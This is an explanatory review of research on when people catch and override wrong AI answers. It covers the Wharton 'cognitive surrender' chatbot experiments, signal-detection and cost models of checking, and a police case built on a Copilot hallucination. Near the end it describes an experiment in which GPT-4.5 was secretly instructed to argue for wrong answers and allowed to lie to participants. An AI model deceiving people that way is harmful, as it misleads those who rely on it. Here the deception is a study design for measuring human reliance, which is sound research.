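# Who Overrules a Faulty AI: Cognitive Ability, Trust in AI and Differences Between Users in Correcting Machine Errors

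## What it means to overrule a machine, and how users are compared

Overriding an AI system means rejecting its advice and giving a different answer. The override succeeds if the new answer is right. Psychologists and computer scientists study how people do this with medical software, automated controls and chatbots, and one of their questions is why some users catch a wrong answer that others accept. The suspected causes include reasoning ability, enjoyment of effortful thinking, trust in AI, expertise, and how accurately people judge their own knowledge.

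In October 2025 West Midlands Police, an English force, backed a ban on supporters of the Israeli football club Maccabi Tel Aviv, whose team was to play at Aston Villa on 6 November. The force failed to catch an AI error in its evidence, which mentioned an earlier match between Maccabi Tel Aviv and West Ham. No such match took place, as a list of West Ham's past fixtures would have shown. The error came from a query to Microsoft Copilot, an AI assistant, and according to the British broadcaster LBC, claims from that query reached officials and members of parliament (MPs). The chief constable first told MPs that the force did not use AI and blamed one person's Google search. He later apologised, according to Steerpike, a political column in *The Spectator*. A parliamentary committee found that the force had shown "confirmation bias" and had failed to do "even basic due diligence".

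### From asking to answering

Overruling an AI takes four steps: consulting it, suspecting an error, rejecting its answer and finding a better one. A person can fail at any of them, and different traits could matter at each.

Whether people consult an AI depends partly on their trust in AI, meaning their stated belief that it is reliable. People with little trust may never ask, so they avoid the machine's errors but also miss its right answers. People who like working things out may also ask less. Most experiments skip this step by showing participants the advice whether they want it or not.

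To suspect an error, a user needs either knowledge that makes it stand out or a habit of doubting answers that read well. The AI often gives no warning. In November 2026, the testing firm Artificial Analysis reported a "hallucination rate" of 59% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra at its highest effort setting (*OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index*, 2026). The rate measures how often a model guesses when it does not know the answer to a factual question, not how many of all its answers are wrong. Only one model did better than Astra on the accuracy part of the same test. So a user of a leading model gets mostly right answers, mixed with some guesses that look the same.

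A user who suspects that a machine's answer is wrong may still accept it, thinking that the machine probably knows better. To decide whether to reject it, the user has to weigh their own judgment against the machine's answer. Good calibration should help with this. A person is well calibrated when their confidence in their own answers closely matches how often they are right. Someone who underrates their own knowledge will give up right answers when the machine gives wrong ones.

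Finding a better answer takes either expertise in the subject or fluid intelligence, the ability to solve unfamiliar problems by reasoning. Sometimes this step is trivial, as when the police only had to delete the West Ham match, but a doctor who rejects a wrong diagnosis still has to find the right one.

Few studies measure all of this. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026) reviews experiments in which people encountered AI errors and groups the experiments by whether they measured scepticism, verification or reliance. Several measured only reliance. Such an experiment can show that a participant accepted a wrong answer, but not whether the participant had noticed the error.

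### Right and wrong advice, followed and rejected

Advice is right or wrong, and the user follows it or rejects it, which makes four outcomes. Following right advice and rejecting wrong advice are both appropriate reliance, following wrong advice is overreliance, and rejecting right advice is underreliance. These are the standard terms, used by Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022) in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*. Overreliance gets most of the attention, but *The Decision to Verify* (2026) cites research in which some users were reluctant to rely on an AI's predictions even when these were far more accurate than people's own, and explanations did not overcome this reluctance.

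Terms such as overreliance change meaning slightly with the design of the experiment. In many studies, participants answer alone, then see the AI's advice, then answer again. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) uses this design and counts overreliance only when a participant first answers correctly, then switches to the AI's wrong answer. A participant who made the same mistake as the AI before seeing its advice doesn't count, although the final answer is just as wrong. Two studies can therefore report different rates of overreliance for the same behavior.

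Experimenters usually make the AI give wrong answers on purpose, called planted errors, so that they know for certain when a participant should reject its advice. Testing users only on planted errors can be misleading, because it doesn't measure how often they follow right advice. For example, an imaginary user, Anna, follows 84% of right advice and 16% of wrong advice. Another, Ben, follows 98% of right advice and 50% of wrong advice. In an experiment with only planted errors, Anna rejects 84% of them and Ben rejects half, so Anna looks like a much better judge.

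She isn't. Signal detection theory, which grew out of research on picking faint signals out of noise, separates how well a person tells two kinds of thing apart from how readily the person says yes. For advice, the measure of discrimination is

d' = z(follow rate on right advice) − z(follow rate on wrong advice)

The function z converts a percentage into the point on the bell curve below which that share of the curve lies, measured in standard deviations from the middle. So z(50%) is 0, z(84%) is about 1, z(16%) is about −1 and z(98%) is about 2.05. Anna's d' is 1 − (−1), or 2, and Ben's is 2.05 − 0, or 2.05. They tell right advice from wrong about equally well, but Ben needs less persuading to follow it. A second number, c, measures this difference. It is minus one half of the sum of the same two z values, which gives 0 for Anna and about −1 for Ben. A negative c means that a user leans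 towards following advice, and a positive c towards rejecting it.

Both numbers depend on how often a participant follows right advice, so they can't be computed from an experiment that contains only planted errors. The calculation also assumes that the persuasiveness of answers follows a bell curve, equally wide for right and wrong answers. It fails when a participant follows all of the right advice or none of the wrong advice, because z becomes infinite. Researchers avoid this with a small correction, but the result is coarse when each person completes only a handful of trials.

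Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024), in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, proposed looking at human oversight of AI this way. Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AI advice*, applied the idea to ten existing datasets, with almost 42,000 decisions by 1,229 people on tasks from skin cancer diagnosis to spotting deepfakes. When people's own judgement clashed with the AI's, they rejected its advice 80% of the time if the AI was wrong, but adopted it only 34% of the time if the AI was right. These pooled rates give a d' of about 0.4 and a c of about 0.6, which means people were weak at telling good advice from bad and strongly tended to stick with their first answer.

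In the same data, the AI was wrong in about 23% of all cases. This includes 13% in which the person disagreed with it and about 10% in which the person had independently made the same mistake. Override rates leave out these shared errors, and being more willing to overrule the AI would not help users correct them.

Willingness can also change within an experiment while discrimination stays the same. Benk and Miller (2026), in *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*, gave 290 people word puzzles and asked them to judge whether a theme was present, some with recommendations from an AI that was right 70% of the time. They computed d' and c for the puzzles, not for the advice. The recommendations did not change how well participants told real themes from false ones, but they lowered the amount of evidence participants wanted before saying yes. Participants who knew more about this sort of task had higher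 d' and about the same threshold as everyone else. Benk and Miller conclude that experts are as susceptible to the shift as novices, but their data do not establish this. The participants came from the general public, and finding no link between knowledge and threshold does not test whether knowledge reduces the effect of a recommendation.

### What overriding adds to accuracy

Discrimination is still not the thing that a hospital or a police force wants, which is right answers. Let p be the AI's accuracy, w the share of wrong advice that a user overrides, r the share of right advice that the user overrides, and q the chance that the user's own answer is right. Compared with following the AI every time, overriding changes accuracy by

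(1 − p)·w·q − p·r·(1 − q)

The first part is the gain from cases where the AI is wrong, the user rejects its answer and the user's own answer is right. The second part is the loss from cases where the AI is right and the user replaces its answer with a wrong one. "Override" here loosely means setting the advice aside and answering afresh, so a user who rejects a right answer can still give that answer with probability q. If every rejection of right advice led to a wrong answer, the loss would be p·r, and all the results for overriders below would be worse.

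A selective user might override 60% of an AI's wrong advice and 5% of its right advice, while an indiscriminate sceptic overrides 60% of all advice. If the AI is right 80% of the time and each user is right half the time on their own, the selective user gains 6 percentage points of accuracy by correcting errors (0.2 × 0.6 × 0.5) and loses 2 by rejecting right advice (0.8 × 0.05 × 0.5), ending at 84%. The sceptic gains the same 6 points but loses 24, ending at 62%.

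| User | Chance that own answer is right | Accuracy with an 80% AI | Accuracy with a 98% AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Follows everything | any | 80% | 98% |
| Selective user | 50% | 84% | 96.2% |
| Indiscriminate sceptic | 50% | 62% | 69.2% |
| Selective user with more skill | 90% | 90.4% | 98.6% |

The selective user and the sceptic catch the same share of errors, but with the 80% AI their final results differ by 22 points, so rejecting errors often doesn't by itself ensure a good result.

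In the right-hand column, where the AI is right 98% of the time, the selective user does worse than someone who follows it blindly, because there are few errors to catch and many right answers to spoil. For a user whose own answers are right half the time, overriding helps only if w / r is greater than p / (1 − p). That threshold is 4 for the 80% AI and 49 for the 98% AI. The selective user's ratio is 12, so overriding stops helping once the AI's accuracy passes about 92%. The threshold is lower for more skilled users, and the same pattern of overriding helps even with the 98% AI if the user's own answers are right 90% of the time.

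So deferring can be rational. Steven Shaw and Gideon Nave of the Wharton School call adopting an AI's answer with minimal scrutiny "cognitive surrender", and on some tasks a person who does this will outscore one who thinks the problem through. But p, the AI's chance of being right, depends on the task, and users rarely know its value. An AI that is right 98% of the time on one type of question may be right 60% of the time on another that looks similar.

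The formula assumes that q is the same for questions the AI gets right and questions it gets wrong. If the questions the AI gets wrong are also hard for people, q is lower where an override could help, and the formula makes overriding look more successful than it is. Berger and colleagues use a similar formula, in which people never change their minds when they already agree with the AI. That suits experiments where participants answer first, but it fits chatbots less well because many users ask before they have an answer of their own.

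### When checking is worth its cost

Nothing so far accounts for the user's time. Vasconcelos and colleagues argue that people choose whether to overrely on an AI by weighing the effort of engaging with a task against the value of a right answer. They tested this on 731 people, who looked for the exit of a maze with help from a simulated AI. Participants overrelied less when a correct answer paid more, and an explanation from the AI reduced overreliance when it made checking much easier than solving the maze alone. A user who overrelies in an experiment that pays little might not do so at work.

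Lijo (2026), in *Counting the Bandages*, calculates how much checking a sensible reviewer of AI drafts would do. Suppose an error takes 5 minutes on average to find and 10 minutes to repair, but takes up 600 minutes of somebody's time if it slips through. The break-even error rate is the finding time divided by the time saved by repairing an error instead of missing it, which is 5/590, or about 0.85%. Below that rate, checking takes more time than it saves. Above it, the best checking time grows with the logarithm of the error rate, and is about 12 minutes for an AI that errs in 10% of drafts. A reviewer who knows the AI's true error rate therefore lets errors through in about 0.85% of drafts for any AI above the threshold, because they spend less time checking a better AI.

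In this model, a reviewer who believes that the AI errs ten times less often than it does saves about 12 minutes per task but, at error rates above 8.5%, loses 33.5 minutes overall once somebody has dealt with the extra errors. One who believes that it errs ten times more often than it does loses only 7 minutes. Lijo concludes that it is better to err towards paranoia. This seems to contradict the poor results of the indiscriminate sceptic, but Lijo assumes that the reviewer finds only real errors and never ruins a good draft, so excess suspicion only wastes time. That assumption is about right when checking means looking up a fixture list, but when it means reasoning through a hard problem again, suspicious people will abandon right answers. Lijo has also tested the model only on AI reviewers, so the results are not evidence about people.

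*Delegation and Verification under AI* (Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi, 2026) models a worker who chooses how much of a task to hand to an AI and how carefully to check the result. For any given level of checking, each additional bit of delegation has the same value to the worker, so if delegating a little is worthwhile, delegating everything is better. A small difference in the ability to detect errors can therefore lead one worker to do the whole task by hand and another to delegate all of it. If real users behave this way, a straight line fitted to the data could be a poor description of how behaviour varies with ability.

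The worker in this model can also check too little from an employer's point of view without being biased or lazy. In Huang and colleagues' illustration, the worker loses 6 units when a task fails and the institution loses 12, so the worker checks only as much as a loss of 6 units justifies.

All these calculations depend on the user's estimate of how often the AI is wrong. *Modeling AI Overreliance as a Complex Adaptive System* (2026) simulates users who can solve a task alone, accept the AI's answer unchecked, or verify it. They get accurate information about the AI's reliability only when they verify. Unchecked use gives them a noisier and more optimistic signal, because unnoticed errors look like successes. *When Should Users Check?* (2025), which models how often people should confirm the steps of a longer AI task, warns that optimistic benchmark scores can lead users to check less or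 not at all. It suggests that as AI improves, occasional checks are worth doing mainly to keep the user's trust accurate, even if they seldom catch an error.

### Measuring the people

Researchers measure some of the relevant traits with tests and others with questionnaires. Tests of fluid intelligence are short and timed, with items such as "What number comes next after 2, 5, 11, 23?" (47, since each number is double the last plus one). The Cognitive Reflection Test, which the economist Shane Frederick introduced in 2005, consists of puzzles with a tempting wrong answer that a little thought corrects. In the best-known puzzle, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, the bat costs a dollar more than the ball, and the test taker has to work out the price of the ball. The tempting answer is ten cents, but the correct one is five. The test seems relevant here because a chatbot's error is also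 a tempting wrong answer, though it comes from outside the user's head. But the test measures arithmetic as well as reflection, and many participants in online studies have seen the puzzles before.

Need for cognition is how much a person seeks out and enjoys effortful thinking. The psychologists John Cacioppo and Richard Petty developed the usual questionnaire, in which people rate statements such as "I would prefer complex to simple problems." Questionnaires on trust in AI similarly ask people to rate statements such as "I can rely on this system to give correct answers." Trust here is an attitude, so a person can trust a system and still check its answers. Both measures rely on self-reports, which matters most when the outcome is self-reported too, because someone who likes to look thoughtful can claim both to enjoy hard problems and to check everything.

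Expertise has no standard scale. Researchers measure it by years of practice, a knowledge test, or accuracy on the task without AI. In an accuracy test, a dermatologist might see a photograph and answer the question "Is this mole malignant?" To measure calibration, researchers ask "How sure are you, from 0 to 100%?" after each answer and compare the person's average confidence with the percentage of answers they got right. A person who is 80% sure on average and right 60% of the time is overconfident by 20 points. Even a person who is perfectly calibrated on average may not know which answers to defend against an AI, for example if they say 60% every time and get 60% right.

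Three statistics describe how the traits relate to overriding. The standard deviation measures how widely people spread around the average. On a bell curve, a person one standard deviation above the average outscores about 84% of people. A correlation runs from −1 to 1 and describes how closely two measures move together. If the correlation between a trait and overriding is 0.3, the best guess is that a person one standard deviation above average on the trait will be 0.3 standard deviations above average in overriding. The square of the correlation is the share of the variation in overriding that the trait accounts for. Here that is 9%, so many people will not fit the pattern.

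An odds ratio is the factor by which the odds of an outcome change, usually for each standard deviation increase in a trait. Odds are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't, so a user who overrides 20% of errors has odds of 0.25. An odds ratio of 2 doubles those odds to 0.5, which raises the override rate by 13 percentage points, to 33%. Odds ratios sound bigger than the changes they describe, especially when the rate is already high. For a user who already overrides 90% of errors, the same ratio adds only 5 points.

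Short experiments tend to understate all of these links. If each participant meets only a few planted errors, their score depends heavily on luck and can't correlate strongly with anything. The traits also overlap. People who do well on tests of fluid intelligence tend to do well on the Cognitive Reflection Test, so researchers who measure only one may attribute the other's effect to it.

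## The Wharton experiments with a chatbot made to give wrong answers

In *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, Shaw and Nave (2026) tested whether trust in AI, need for cognition and fluid intelligence predict who catches an AI's errors. They measured all three in the same people and planted the chatbot's errors, so they knew exactly when it was wrong. Their pooled analysis of three experiments covered 1,372 people and 9,593 trials. People who reported more trust in AI followed its wrong answers more often, and people who scored higher on fluid intelligence or need for cognition tended to follow them less. But participants rated their trust only after using the chatbot, and the planted errors were mistakes that many people make without AI.

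### Seven puzzles and an optional chatbot

Participants solved seven puzzles from a longer version of the Cognitive Reflection Test and typed in their answers. Nave and a colleague had reworded the puzzles in earlier work so that people who knew the bat-and-ball problem would be less likely to recognise them.

A chat window running GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, appeared beside the puzzle. Participants could ignore it or ask it about anything, and they could submit any answer. Hidden instructions controlled only its replies about the puzzle on the screen. In those replies, it gave at random either the right answer or the tempting wrong one, with a short explanation. On the bat-and-ball puzzle, it would answer either five cents, which is right, or ten cents, which is wrong.

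In Study 1, 359 people came to a university laboratory, where 121 worked alone and 238 had the chatbot. Study 2 had 485 participants, most of them online. They had the chatbot on every puzzle except one, which was placed at random, and 228 of them had only 30 seconds per puzzle. Study 3 used the same arrangement with 450 people online, but instead of a time limit, 238 of them earned 20 cents and an entry in a $20 lottery for each right answer and learned straight after each puzzle whether they had got it right.

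After the puzzles, participants rated their trust in AI on a three-item questionnaire and their need for cognition on a five-item one. They then had two minutes for a 13-question test of fluid intelligence.

### How the chatbot changed accuracy

In Study 1, people working alone got 45.8% of the puzzles right. People with the chatbot got 71.0% right when it was set to give the right answer and 31.5% when it was set to give a wrong one. The chatbot figures include the nearly half of puzzles on which participants never opened the chat. When participants did ask the chatbot about a puzzle, they followed 92.7% of its right answers and 79.8% of its wrong ones.

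Constantin (2026), in *Wharton researchers coined 'cognitive surrender'*, reported that people accepted wrong AI answers 80% of the time, but did not mention that this figure covers only cases where people chose to ask the chatbot. Participants opened the chat on 52.8% of the puzzles for which it was set to give a wrong answer, so they followed the wrong answer on about 42% of those puzzles.

The time limit in Study 2 lowered accuracy with and without the chatbot. It had little effect on how often people followed wrong advice, which was 72.3% of the time with the limit and 74.6% without. But it made rejecting that advice less useful. In Shaw and Nave's pooled analysis, people under time pressure replaced the chatbot's wrong answer with the right one in only 6.2% of cases, and failed to find the right one in another 13.8%. Some of these failures may be people who ran out of time, since Shaw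 and Nave counted that as a wrong answer. (The same analysis implies that people followed 80% of the wrong advice, not 72.3%, perhaps because it treats timeouts differently.)

Pay and feedback had a much larger effect. In Study 3, people who received both overrode 42.3% of the wrong answers the chatbot gave when they consulted it, compared with 20.0% for people who received neither. Those with pay and feedback also followed slightly more of the right answers, 92.2% compared with 87.6%.

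In The Capitol Forum's *Transcript of Conference Call on "Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial"* (2026), Nave described the key finding as people ending up worse off than they would have been without the AI. That is true of the puzzles with wrong advice. It is not true of all the puzzles together:

| Group | Accuracy without the chatbot | Accuracy with the chatbot, all puzzles |
|---|---|---|
| Study 1 | 45.8% | about 51% |
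| Study 2, no time limit | 46.9% | 51.9% |
| Study 2, 30 seconds | 32.6% | 38.9% |
| Study 3, no pay or feedback | 42.4% | 49.6% |
| Study 3, pay and feedback | 64.2% | 63.3% |

The 51% figure is the midpoint of 71.0% and 31.5%, since the chatbot was wrong about half the time. In Studies 2 and 3, accuracy without the chatbot is based on one puzzle per person, so differences of a few points could be chance. Still, access to the chatbot seems to have helped slightly in four of the five groups and made almost no difference in the fifth. Someone who copied all its answers would have scored about 50%, a little better than the average person working alone in Study 1.

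Access to the chatbot also made people more confident. In Study 1, average confidence was 77.0% with the chatbot and 65.3% without it. Both groups were overconfident, by about 26 points with the chatbot and 20 without. In Study 3, where participants rated each answer separately, confidence rose from 77.5% to 82.2%, about as much as accuracy did. It is more worrying that the ratings were no lower on puzzles with wrong advice than on puzzles with right advice, because people need some sense of which answers to doubt. The ratings were still somewhat informative, since an answer that a participant rated 10 points higher had 22% better odds of being right.

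### How well people told right answers from wrong

The rates at which people followed the chatbot's right and wrong answers can be used to calculate d', the measure of discrimination. For people without pay or feedback in Study 3, d' is z(87.6%) − z(80.0%), which is 1.16 − 0.84, or about 0.3. For people with both, it is z(92.2%) − z(57.7%), which is 1.42 − 0.19, or about 1.2. Response bias, c, is about −1.0 for the first group and −0.8 for the second, so both leaned strongly towards following the chatbot. These figures are rough because they come from group rates rather than each person's answers.

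Pay and feedback therefore improved people's ability to tell wrong answers from right ones much more than they increased general suspicion. Without them, people overrode 20.0% of wrong answers and 12.4% of right ones, a difference that was not statistically significant. Discrimination in Study 1 was between the levels with and without pay and feedback, with a d' of about 0.6.

There are two likely reasons for the improvement, and the experiment can't separate them. People who stood to earn money may have worked harder on the puzzles, and they did solve more of them without help. The feedback also showed them that following the chatbot could lead to a wrong answer, which nobody had told the other group. An employer who paid for accuracy but couldn't quickly tell workers which answers were right might see a smaller effect. Even people who had both the chance to earn money and the feedback followed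 more than half of the wrong answers they asked for.

### Trust, need for cognition and fluid intelligence

The table below shows odds ratios per standard deviation, so a figure above 1 means people with more of the trait showed the behavior more often. "Uncertain" marks results that are not statistically significant at the usual threshold.

| Outcome | Trust in AI | Need for cognition | Fluid intelligence |
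|---|---|---|---|
| Study 1: opening the chat | 1.64 | 0.65 | 0.70 (uncertain) |
| Study 1: following a wrong answer after asking | 3.47 | 0.74 (uncertain) | 0.23 |
| Study 2: following any answer after asking | 2.5 | 0.84 (uncertain) | 1.09 (uncertain) |
| Pooled: following a wrong answer rather than successfully overriding it | 4.36 | 0.46 | 0.37 |

Trust in AI was the most consistent predictor. In Study 1, people who trusted AI more asked the chatbot more often and followed more of its wrong answers. Fluid intelligence was strongly related to whether people overrode wrong answers, but only weakly to how often they asked. People with a high need for cognition asked less often, but when they did, they were not reliably better at rejecting wrong answers.

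Study 1 also measured need for closure, a dislike of leaving questions open. People who scored higher on it were more likely to follow the chatbot's answer after consulting it (odds ratio 2.11), but their scores were not reliably linked to accuracy. Shaw and Nave dropped this questionnaire from the later studies.

The Study 1 estimates for following wrong answers rest on little data. The 238 people with the chatbot received roughly 440 wrong answers, fewer than two each on average, and overrode about 90. The 95% confidence interval for fluid intelligence runs from 0.12 to 0.44, so the link could be anywhere from strong to very strong.

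In Study 2, fluid intelligence did not predict whether people asked the chatbot or followed its advice. The analysis of following pooled right and wrong advice, so it could not show whether people with higher fluid intelligence were better at telling the two apart. Suppose one person follows 90% of right answers and 60% of wrong ones, and another follows 75% of both. The first is the better judge, but if right and wrong answers are equally common, both people follow 75% overall. The result is therefore not evidence for or against the Study 1 finding.

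The same analysis suits trust better, since a trusting person should follow more of both right and wrong advice. This fits the idea that trust lowers the evidence people want before they accept an answer. Trusting people may also be worse at telling right answers from wrong, but Shaw and Nave do not report d' or a similar measure by level of trust. The main text also does not give trait results for Study 3 alone.

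### From odds ratios to people

Shaw and Nave's pooled analysis covers every case in which a participant asked the chatbot and got a wrong answer. Participants followed the wrong answer in 73.2% of these cases, which Shaw and Nave call cognitive surrender. They overrode it and solved the puzzle in 19.7%, and overrode it but still got the puzzle wrong in the remaining 7.1%.

The pooled odds ratios in the table compare the first two outcomes. Leaving out the failed overrides, people surrendered in about 79% of cases. Applying the odds ratios to that figure gives these approximate rates of surrender:

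| Trait | One standard deviation below average | Average | One standard deviation above average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trust in AI | 46% | 79% | 94% |
| Need for cognition | 89% | 79% | 63% |
| Fluid intelligence | 91% | 79% | 58% |

The true differences between groups of people are probably smaller, because Shaw and Nave's models give each participant a separate baseline, which usually produces larger odds ratios than the plain percentages do. In Study 1, for example, accuracies of 71.0% and 31.5% correspond to an odds ratio of 5.3, while the model's figure is about 14. If the odds ratio for trust shrinks to the same degree on a logarithmic scale, the range of 46% to 94% becomes about 60% to 90%. That is still a big difference, but many trusting people would override some errors, and most distrustful people would follow more errors than they corrected.

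Need for cognition has a much stronger link with surrender in the pooled data than in Study 1 or Study 2. This may be partly because the comparison counts an override only if the participant found the right answer, so anything that makes people better at the puzzles looks like resistance to the chatbot. When Shaw and Nave instead looked at how much accuracy depended on whether the chatbot was right, the odds ratio for need for cognition was a modest 0.83, compared with 0.69 for fluid intelligence and 2.81 for trust.

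Dolan (2026), in *High trust in AI leaves individuals vulnerable to "cognitive surrender," study finds*, wrote that people who enjoy deep thinking recognised and rejected wrong outputs more often. The pooled result fits that description, but in Study 1 these people seem to have avoided wrong outputs mostly by not consulting the chatbot.

### AI-Users and Independents

Shaw and Nave also divided participants in Studies 2 and 3 by how often they opened the chat. They called those who opened it at least twice "AI-Users" and the rest "Independents". Study 2 had 315 AI-Users and 170 Independents.

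Without a time limit, the AI-Users in Study 2 got 80.0% of puzzles right when the chatbot had the right answer and 20.4% when it had the wrong one. The Independents got 51.5% right, and the chatbot's answer made no reliable difference because they almost never asked for it. Avoiding the planted errors this way required no skill at spotting them.

They also missed the chatbot's right answers. The AI-Users' two figures average about 50%, so neither approach was clearly better. With 30 seconds per puzzle, the AI-Users averaged about 42% and the Independents 34.0%. A more accurate chatbot would have put the AI-Users well ahead in both conditions.

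The two groups had nearly identical fluid intelligence scores, 6.12 and 6.16 out of 13. The AI-Users reported more trust in AI, 4.44 against 3.45, and slightly less need for cognition, 3.36 against 3.57. Shaw and Nave present both differences as highly significant, but there is an error in the tests, which have more than 2,000 degrees of freedom although only 485 people took part. Degrees of freedom roughly count the independent pieces of information behind a test, so a comparison of two groups of people can't have more of them than there are people.

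The analysis probably counted each person seven times, once for each puzzle, which would make the test statistics about 2.6 times too large (the square root of seven). Dividing by that factor lowers the statistic for trust from 15.0 to 5.7, which is still very strong evidence. The statistic for need for cognition falls from 6.2 to 2.3, a result that chance alone would produce about one time in 50. In another analysis from the same study, which avoids this problem, trust clearly predicted who became an AI-User and need for cognition did not.

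### A mistake people make anyway

Shaw told The Capitol Forum that people who take this test alone generally give either the right answer or the tempting wrong one, and the chatbot's planted error was always the tempting one. Some participants counted as following the chatbot must therefore have reached the same answer themselves, without being misled by it.

The figures from Study 1 allow a rough estimate of how many wrong answers the chatbot caused. People working alone got 54% of the puzzles wrong, mostly by giving the tempting answer, if Shaw is right. People who asked the chatbot and received the tempting answer gave it 80% of the time. If they were otherwise like the people who worked alone, the chatbot caused about 26 of the 80 wrong answers in every 100 cases, and the participants would have been wrong anyway in the other 54.

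The fall in accuracy gives nearly the same estimate. On puzzles where the chatbot was set to give wrong answers, accuracy was 14.3 points lower than without the chatbot. Participants consulted it on only 52.8% of those puzzles, so the loss was about 27 points when they did.

This is still a serious effect, because more than half of the people who would have solved a puzzle alone (about 26 of every 46) gave a wrong answer after asking the chatbot. That share is the better figure to compare with experiments that count overreliance only when a person abandons a correct first answer. By the same reasoning, right advice changed about 47 answers in 100, so the chatbot did more good than harm overall.

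It also limits what the experiments can show about other kinds of error. A tempting error agrees with the user's own first thought, so it doesn't seem strange. With an invented football match, the user starts with no opinion and has to look the match up, so the traits that help with a misleading puzzle may be of little use.

### Whether the traits explain the overrides

The experiments don't establish the claim in Dolan's headline that trust causes surrender, because participants rated their trust after using the chatbot. Two people might trust AI equally at the start, but one notices a wrong answer, overrides it, and then rates AI lower than the other, who noticed nothing. Lower trust would then predict overriding, even though noticing the error had caused the difference in trust. The feedback in Study 3 would have made this more likely, since it exposed errors that people had missed.

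Some of the trust probably came before the chatbot use. The Independents had seen at most one of the chatbot's answers and the AI-Users had seen more, so its errors can't explain why the Independents trusted AI less. But using the chatbot may have raised the AI-Users' trust, if they took its wrong answers for right ones. Asking about trust a few days before the puzzles would mostly settle which came first.

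Fluid intelligence is less open to that objection, because seven puzzles are unlikely to change a person's score on a reasoning test. But fluid intelligence overlaps with the Cognitive Reflection Test, so people with high scores may override the chatbot simply because they know the answer. Separating knowledge from vigilance would require knowing how each person would have answered alone. The experiments provide little evidence of this, because people with the chatbot were given no puzzles without it in Study 1 and only one each in Studies 2 and 3.

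If intelligent people caught these errors because they could solve the puzzles, they might do no better than anyone else at spotting a false claim about an unfamiliar law. This matters a great deal for questions that the checker can't answer unaided, but hardly at all for checking arithmetic, where the person choosing a checker wants someone who knows the answers.

The odds ratios for following the chatbot describe only people who chose to ask it, and people with different traits may have asked for different reasons. Someone who has solved the puzzle and wants confirmation can compare the chatbot's answer with their own, while someone who is stuck has nothing to compare it with. If people with high fluid intelligence mostly ask for confirmation, they will override more errors without being any more sceptical.

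Shaw defends making the chatbot optional. He told Dolan that an experiment that simply presents a ready-made AI answer leaves out people's choices about using the chatbot, including when to open it and what to ask. That's a good reason for the design if the aim is to learn how people use chatbots, but running both versions would help show how people judge advice. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026) reports experiments of both kinds, which measured whether people declined to answer. In the earlier experiments participants chose whether to consult a model, and in the fourth they saw its advice beside every question. A similar pair of experiments with planted errors and measures of traits would show how much the Wharton results depend on which people choose to consult the chatbot.

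Deceiving participants may also have affected the results. Collins (2026), in *The AI behind the curtain*, criticises research on human–AI interaction for misleading participants, though he doesn't discuss Shaw and Nave. He points out that people who suspect a trick change their behaviour, and that people who take part in many online studies learn to expect one. If more intelligent participants were quicker to suspect that the chatbot was rigged, some of their overrides would reflect experience with psychology experiments rather than with AI.

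Collins also objects to an experiment that told people an AI was 85% accurate and then gave them much worse advice, because those people had good reason to trust it. Shaw and Nave made no such claim about accuracy, but people who had used ChatGPT had reason to expect it to get simple arithmetic right, so following it was sensible. People who got no feedback also had no warning that it would be wrong half the time. Shaw and Nave themselves write that surrender is "not inherently irrational", and Nave told The Capitol Forum that it makes sense when the AI is right.

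### "System 3" and the work still to do

The experiments are part of a larger theory. Many psychologists divide thinking into System 1, which is fast and intuitive, and System 2, which is slow and deliberate. Shaw and Nave add System 3, which is reasoning done outside the brain, in an AI. In cognitive offloading, a person hands part of a problem to a tool, such as a calculator, but stays in charge of the reasoning. In cognitive surrender, the person hands over the reasoning too.

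Shaw and Nave infer this difference from participants' answers rather than observing it directly. They classify a case as surrender if the person gave the chatbot's wrong answer, and as offloading if the person rejected it and found the right one. Someone who thought hard and was persuaded therefore counts as having surrendered, while someone who ignored the chatbot's answer and solved the puzzle alone counts as having offloaded, although the chatbot contributed nothing to the solution. Their theory predicts that people who surrender give shorter justifications, but participants didn't have to justify their answers.

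The two-system models that the theory builds on are also disputed. De Neys (2022), in *Advancing theorizing about fast-and-slow thinking*, argues that critical assumptions of these models are "poorly conceived". The results about overriding don't depend on this dispute, and a psychologist could accept them while rejecting all three systems.

Shaw and Nave released the paper in January 2026. Shaw's Wharton School staff page, *Steven Shaw*, lists it without a journal, and no journal version, direct replication or peer-reviewed critique seems to have appeared. Other researchers have nevertheless adopted the term. *Faster Completion, Less Learning* (2026) uses it to explain why students with access to generative AI retained less mathematics. The same habit may be the cause, but learning less is a different outcome from accepting a wrong answer.

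Shaw calls the experiments "a clean demonstration of the phenomenon rather than a complete map". The main gaps he and Nave list are that they used one kind of puzzle in a controlled setting and that participants could not get to know the chatbot over weeks or months. Shaw plans field studies in medicine, law and education, where wrong answers have more serious consequences than losing the 20 cents at stake in the experiments.

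In an interview for Knowledge at Wharton's *Is AI Changing How We Make Decisions?*, Nave suggested that companies may one day want to consider a person's tendency to surrender before hiring them. This would make sense only if the tendency were stable, which these experiments didn't test. Each participant took part in only one session, so someone who surrendered on seven puzzles might have overridden the chatbot a month later.

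## Experiments with chatbots that argue for wrong answers

Shaw and Nave's chatbot was right or wrong at random, so people could learn little about how much to rely on it. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) tested whether people adjust to a chatbot that is consistently right or consistently wrong. Their chatbot also argued for its answer in a live conversation instead of just giving a short explanation. People adjusted when they learned the right answer after each conversation. Without that feedback, a chatbot that had been wrong four times in a row was about as persuasive as one that had been right four times.

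### Five conversations with an advisor

Participants first answered 30 two-option questions alone and rated their confidence in each answer from 0% to 100%. The questions covered physics, probability, logic and general facts, and many were counterintuitive. One asked which way a helium balloon moves inside a car that accelerates forwards (forwards). In the first experiment, participants got 49% right, no better than guessing.

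Participants then discussed five of the questions with an advisor and answered those again. In the first three experiments, the advisor was OpenAI's GPT-4.5, which had hidden instructions to defend a particular answer and was allowed to lie. Participants knew only that the advisor might not always be correct and that they should think critically. In the first four conversations, the advisor defended the right answer every time, half the time or never, depending on the group. In the fifth, which was the test, the advisor always disagreed with the participant's first answer.

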